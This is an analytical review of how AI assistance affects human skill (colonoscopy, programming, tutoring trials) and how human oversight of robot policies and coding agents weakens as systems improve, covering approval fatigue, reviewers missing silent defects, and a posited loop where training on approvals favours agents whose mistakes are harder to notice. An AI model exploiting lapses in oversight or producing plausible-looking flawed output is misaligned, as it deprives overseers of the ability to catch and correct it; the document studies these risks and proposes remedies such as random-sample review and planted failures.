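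The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients, and they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, as in the button-pressing experiment.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, more than they found without AI in the same period but less than the 28.4% they had found before the system arrived. If the system helped, as it had in an earlier trial, and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. Either the doctors were also searching less carefully when they used AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

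A stronger study would have included similar centres that never introduced AI and followed them over the same months. If their detection rate had held steady while the rate at the centres using AI fell, AI would be a much more likely cause.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years, especially for doctors who still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Such a change would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and it might disappear once AI was permanently removed.

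van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a third explanation. A doctor whose AI reliably points out growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and argue that it becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

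In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating. They compare its result with that of a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which they cite as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. That evidence is less reassuring about hand control than the experiment with the 16 pilots.

### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

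| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

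Small studies can miss a real effect, so the confidence interval also matters. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss of that size is therefore unlikely in the Norwegian group, though a smaller one is possible.

The trial doesn't directly contradict the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may have an effect that fades once it is removed. They also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so they could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones.

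This trial had no comparison group without AI either. The third period came about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning by the less experienced doctors in that time could have hidden some skill loss. Three of these doctors also did at most 25 examinations each after the AI was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from a single before-and-after comparison as a reason for further research rather than a demonstrated effect. The evidence so far gives some reason to worry about how experienced doctors work between AI-assisted examinations, but little to suggest that they permanently lose the ability to find growths.

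### Never learning the skill

People who start their training with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced colleagues risk losing. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees using AI at an Austrian hospital detected adenomas in 42.9% of patients, and experts using AI in 39.8%. In earlier years, trainees without AI had detected them in 21.5%. The study did not test whether the trainees who used AI could find adenomas without it, so the results don't show how much skill they had acquired.

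In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The researchers struggled to keep the other half from using AI. In early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, much like the crowd workers paid to write summaries. The researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

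The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was in debugging, or working out why code fails, which is a skill people need when they check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

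People in the AI group used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
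| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who let the AI write everything. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who wanted to understand the library may have learned more whatever tool they had.

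People took the quiz right after the tasks, so it measured what they had learned in about half an hour, not what they remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, where users need to ask fewer questions and so have less reason to think about the task.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Most users improved more slowly when their practice showed stronger signs of AI use, but those who had qualified for leading competitions did not. Users chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the pattern doesn't show that AI slowed them down. Those who had qualified may have been the people who used AI to support their practice instead of replacing it.

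### When AI help teaches

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together randomized trials that measured what people could do after practising with AI. Five other groups ran the trials: Bastani, Liu, Barcaui, Contractor and Reyes, and Kumar, some with colleagues.

| Trial | People | Help during practice | Unaided performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani | About 1,000 | GPT-4 that could give answers | 17% lower exam scores |
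| Bastani | Same trial | GPT-4 that gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Liu | 1,222 | AI assistance | 0.42 standard deviations worse |
| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations better |
| Kumar | 968 | AI feedback on people's own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations better |

A loss of 0.42 standard deviations would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. Performance during practice was a poor guide to learning. In Bastani's trial, high-school students whose AI could give answers did 48% better on math practice problems than students without AI, but did worse than them on the exam.

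Fan suggests that the result depends on who does the thinking. In Kumar's trial, people practised responding with empathy, and the AI assessed their attempts. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked the AI for explanations kept most of their gains, while those who had it generate text lost theirs once they no longer had it. But in that trial, as in Shen and Tamkin's, people chose how to use the AI. Bastani's trial gives stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided who got hints and who could get answers, though they didn't control how much thinking each student did.

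People can also learn physical tasks from automated guidance, as the novices with the headset probably did when they taught a robot to get through a maze.

Fan separates people who already have a skill from people who are still forming one. Different remedies suit the two groups. An experienced pilot may need only occasional practice to maintain a skill, but a beginner has to build it first. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand control assumes thorough early training and may not hold if airlines reduce that training.

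### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, they can practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as responses to particular faults. Bainbridge noted that the most successful systems, where operators rarely take over, may need the most spending on training.

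Some operators are keen to practise. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

Practice has to include the skill that is fading. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director still moves the controls, but the automation determines how to move them. Casner and colleagues recommend practising with both turned off, and practising navigation and fault diagnosis more often. Computer-based simulators may be enough for these cognitive skills, which would make practice much cheaper than flying. The pilots who had rehearsed puzzling readings showed no apparent benefit, which suggests that the faults need to vary and come as a surprise.

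For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI did cause the fall, working without it some of the time was not enough to prevent it.

One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it. Bainbridge argued that knowledge develops through use and feedback, and AI-free days let doctors use their knowledge without giving them feedback. A hospital could have doctors examine recordings on their own and then compare their findings with the AI's, but none of these studies tested this.

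Doctors who practise on patients without AI may also miss more adenomas. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that got the same benefit would miss adenomas in about 14 more of every 100 patients it examined with the AI off. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so switching it off might make almost no difference to their patients. Practising on recordings avoids the problem.

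Another option is to change the tool so that people keep thinking while they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback that encourages people to reflect on their own thinking reduces how much of it they hand over to a language model. Reflection alone may not be enough for beginners. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which those given specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those given only prompts to reflect, although students can revise their work without learning from it.

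Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling. Hospitals can at least check for it, and Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking each doctor's results with and without AI separately, because a combined figure can hide a loss. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced. The doctor then uses AI for half of the examinations and finds adenomas in 40% of those patients but only 22% of the rest. The overall rate has risen to 31%, even though the doctor has become worse at working alone.

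## What happens to corrections and oversight as the system improves

A falling number of takeovers can hide a decline in the supervisor's ability to notice failures, much as a hospital's combined detection rate can hide a loss of skill. In robot training, the harm can spread further because the supervisor's takeovers also train the next policy.

### The feedback loop, link by link

Corrections improve the policy, which then needs fewer takeovers. The supervisor has less reason to watch closely and gets less practice at taking over, so the remaining corrections come later and are less skilful. Some failures go uncorrected. If the training method treats uncorrected behaviour as good, the next policy learns to copy those failures.

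*I3L* measured the start of this loop across eight tasks. Takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4% from the first round of corrections to the fourth, and the time a person spent in control fell by 72%. When tested alone, the final policies succeeded 93.9% of the time on average, so they had improved.

There is also some evidence for the last step of the loop. In the strawberry task, training on everything recorded lowered the success rate to 0.4% after one round, and three more rounds of corrections repaired little of the damage. But those recordings included the bad movements that led up to each takeover, so missed failures alone would probably do less damage.

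Evidence that supervisors pay less attention as a system improves comes mostly from outside imitation learning. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) links the change from doing a task to supervising it with over-reliance, lower vigilance and missed failures. Zhu and colleagues asked their supervisors to tolerate larger mistakes as the policy improved, so they assumed that attention would decline and did not test whether it did.

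| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections improve the policy | Measured | Robot tasks in *I3L* |
| A better policy needs fewer takeovers | Measured | The same tasks |
| Supervisors attend less when failures are rare | Inferred | Measured in laboratory monitoring tasks, not in robot training |
| Supervisors who seldom take over lose skill | Inferred | Mixed results from pilots and doctors |
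| Less attentive supervisors correct later | Inferred | Assumed by Zhu and colleagues, who also saw some unplanned delays |
| Late corrections train a worse policy | Measured | A simulated humanoid with a program as supervisor |
| Failures that count as approved train a worse policy | Measured in some tasks | Strawberry picking and highway driving, but not the fridge task |
| The whole loop, over many rounds | Untested | None |

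No published study appears to have followed the same supervisors over repeated training rounds and measured how many failures they missed. The closest study is the mug-hanging experiment in *I3L*. By the end of its three rounds, 40–55% of each operator's attempts had needed no takeover. The researchers did not report whether any of those attempts contained a mistake the operator missed. They also counted only the time operators spent in control, not the time spent watching.

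The loop may correct itself if missed failures make the policy obviously worse. The supervisor would then see more failures and probably become more alert, since people detect a larger share of faults when faults are common. Failures that are hard to notice would not have this effect. For example, a robot could leave more and more screws half turned and still look as reliable as before. From the evidence, I expect the policy to keep improving at whatever its supervisor notices and stay poor at the rest.

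### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 attempts by an early policy and later watches 1,000 by a much better one. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 2% |
| Failures | 200 | 20 |
| Share the supervisor notices | 95% | 60% |
| Corrections | 190 | 12 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 8 |
| Missed failures among attempts without a takeover | 1.2% | 0.8% |

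The later policy fails a tenth as often, but the supervisor misses almost as many failures as before. Attempts without a takeover are slightly less likely to be failures than they were. However, the early data contains 19 corrections for every missed failure, while the later data contains only three for every two, so a policy trained on the later data sees a larger share of failures go uncorrected.

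Supervising the later policy also feels very different from supervising the early one. The four household tasks in *I3L* averaged about 83 seconds each, so 1,000 attempts take about 23 hours. The supervisor takes over about every seven minutes with the early policy and about every two hours with the later one.

### Why fewer takeovers can mislead

If every takeover responds to a real failure, the expected number of takeovers is

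$$K = N f d$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *f* is the policy's failure rate and *d* is the share of failures that the supervisor notices. A company that counts takeovers knows *K* and *N*, but it can't work out *f* without knowing *d*.

Suppose the later policy keeps failing 2% of the time. If the supervisor's detection rate falls from 95% to 60%, takeovers fall from 19 to 12 per 1,000 attempts. Takeovers would also fall to about 12 if the supervisor still detected 95% of failures and the policy's failure rate dropped to 1.3%, so the two cases look the same on a chart of takeovers.

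Needless takeovers also make the count harder to interpret. A nervous supervisor may interrupt a new robot many times when nothing is wrong, then learn to leave it alone. Takeovers would then fall even though neither the policy nor the supervisor's ability to spot failures had changed.

A separate test of success solves part of the problem, and *I3L* included one. Anthropic also measured both interventions and success when its own staff used Claude Code, a coding agent that writes software and runs commands. From August to December 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled. The agent had clearly become more capable, but success rates don't show whether users still noticed the same share of its remaining mistakes.

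One missed error can have several effects because the same person often teaches the robot, checks its work for safety, and supplies its performance figures. If a supervisor looks away while the robot leaves a screw half turned, the robot gets no correction, the faulty part goes to the customer, and the supervisor records a success.

In the invented example, the failure rate estimated from takeovers is 1.2%, but the real rate is 2%. If the company relies on that estimate and gives each supervisor three robots to watch, supervisors may notice an even smaller share of failures, and the record may look even better.

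### How well people review AI agents

Coding agents provide the most recent evidence on this kind of supervision. Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, people blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

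This is close to a direct measurement of attention falling during supervision. But people who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth request, so some of the fall could come from a change in who was still answering.

Users keep supervising agents as they gain experience, though they require approvals less often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives figures from another Anthropic study. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have changed from checking every step to watching for trouble, or the agent may have done more in each turn when it ran freely, which gave them more to interrupt.

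People who carefully review an agent's finished work may not review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code later wouldn't reveal it.

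In a survey of developers, those who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Most respondents said agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

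In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what reviewers miss. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

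People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 79% of the time, so a company could not have found the bad reviews by asking people how sure they were. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

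Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects participants fixed. If that holds more widely, supervising agents will not be enough to make someone a good reviewer.

Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though users could read the agent's steps and intervene.

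The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it. Their accuracy hardly changed, though the group was too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

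Mistakes were common in both experiments. In the programming study, two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code. People who review an agent that seldom fails may well do worse than the participants did.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that lapses in human review could affect the agents themselves through training. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If developers train on approvals, the next agent may produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which would make the next review shallower. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and do not measure it. If it happens, training would favour output whose mistakes are harder to notice, in addition to repeating the mistakes reviewers missed.

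### Reviewing a random sample

Someone can examine a random sample of attempts instead of treating silence as approval. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early version. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project.

Christiano's essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, on Arbital, describes the procedure. Each time the system needs a human judgment, it consults a person with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten of them, and that person could spend hours on a decision that takes the machine a second.

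Christiano noted that consultations can't become too rare, because someone who steps in once a century may forget what they are supposed to do. But one person can review decisions from thousands of machines, and so stay in practice even if consultations are rare for each machine.

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explained why the decisions a person labels should be chosen at random, after the system has acted. If the system can't predict which decisions will be labelled, those decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest. A dataset of supervisor takeovers has no such guarantee, because it contains only what the supervisor noticed. Christiano expected that most systems wouldn't need the full procedure.

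The guarantee covers only which decisions people judge, so they may still judge them badly. A random sample also contains few rare failures. In the invented example, 8 of the 988 attempts without a takeover are failures. A reviewer who watches recordings of 100 of the 988 attempts, which takes well over two hours, has about a 42% chance of finding no failures. Even 300 attempts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. A reviewer who sees a recording a day later can help improve the next policy but can't prevent an accident that has already happened.

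Kumar also describes Christiano's suggestion that people review the decisions on which their feedback would be most informative. Reviewers should then find more problems per hour. But if the system selects decisions for review based on how uncertain it is, people may never review the mistakes it makes confidently.

### Planting failures

Mitchell and colleagues call planted failures canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training.

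If the supervisor in the invented example catches 30 of 50 planted failures, the detection rate is about 60%. The company can divide the 12 takeovers by 0.6 to estimate that the policy failed 20 times. With only 50 planted failures, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 74%, so the policy may have failed 16 to 26 times. The estimate will also be off if the planted failures are easier or harder to notice than the real ones.

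The programming experiment gives some idea of how feedback on planted faults might affect people. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

Seeing a failure helped people fix silent defects, but the effect faded quickly. They fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but it suggests that an occasional planted failure would not keep someone alert for long.

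Planted failures take up reviewers' time, and someone has to keep them out of the training data. They can also turn into workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such measurements to judge workers' performance, which might lead people to focus on passing the test.

### Separating the teacher from the checker

If one person corrects the robot and another checks its results, a lapse by the first person need not also affect the safety check and the performance figures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who checks an agent's work should not benefit from approving it, which would rule out an operator with a daily quota of successful recordings.

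Suppose the teacher in the invented example catches 12 failures, and a checker who doesn't know which ones also catches 12. If 7 appear on both lists, the checker found 7 of the teacher's 12, or 58%. The checker's 12 are probably about 58% of all the failures, which gives a total of about 21. The company can therefore estimate how many failures were missed, without planting any.

This works only if the two people's misses are unrelated. If both use a camera that can't show a half-turned screw, both will miss it, and the estimate will be too low. The second person also has to be paid and can get bored too. None of the studies here compared policies trained with and without a separate checker, but the programming results suggest choosing checkers for their skill at the task rather than their experience with agents.

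### Leaving the checking to the system

When a system asks for help, people don't have to watch it constantly. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that on harder tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But a system can't ask about a mistake it doesn't detect, and under ThriftyDAgger some attempts still failed with a person available to help.

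A separate program can also do the checking. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than people did, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic made the classifier the default for many users in August 2026. It still let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and if users stop checking because it is so reliable, nobody may notice the kinds of command it misses.

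Many developers want limits on what an agent can do as well as better reliability. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and more than half the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. A mistake that is corrected late does less harm if the action can be undone, no matter who notices it.

### Learning from outcomes

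A training method can also use outcomes instead of the supervisor's actions. Zhu and colleagues improved their highway policy using crashes that were labelled automatically, and such labels don't depend on anyone's attention. However, the system has to fail to produce them, which is harmless in a simulator but could injure someone on a real road.

Training on outcomes also requires measuring the right outcome. All the silent defects in the programming experiment passed the automatic checks, so an agent trained on those results would have learned from them as successes. A company could catch half-turned screws by adding a sensor that measures tightness, but someone first has to realise that screws are coming loose, perhaps by examining a random sample.
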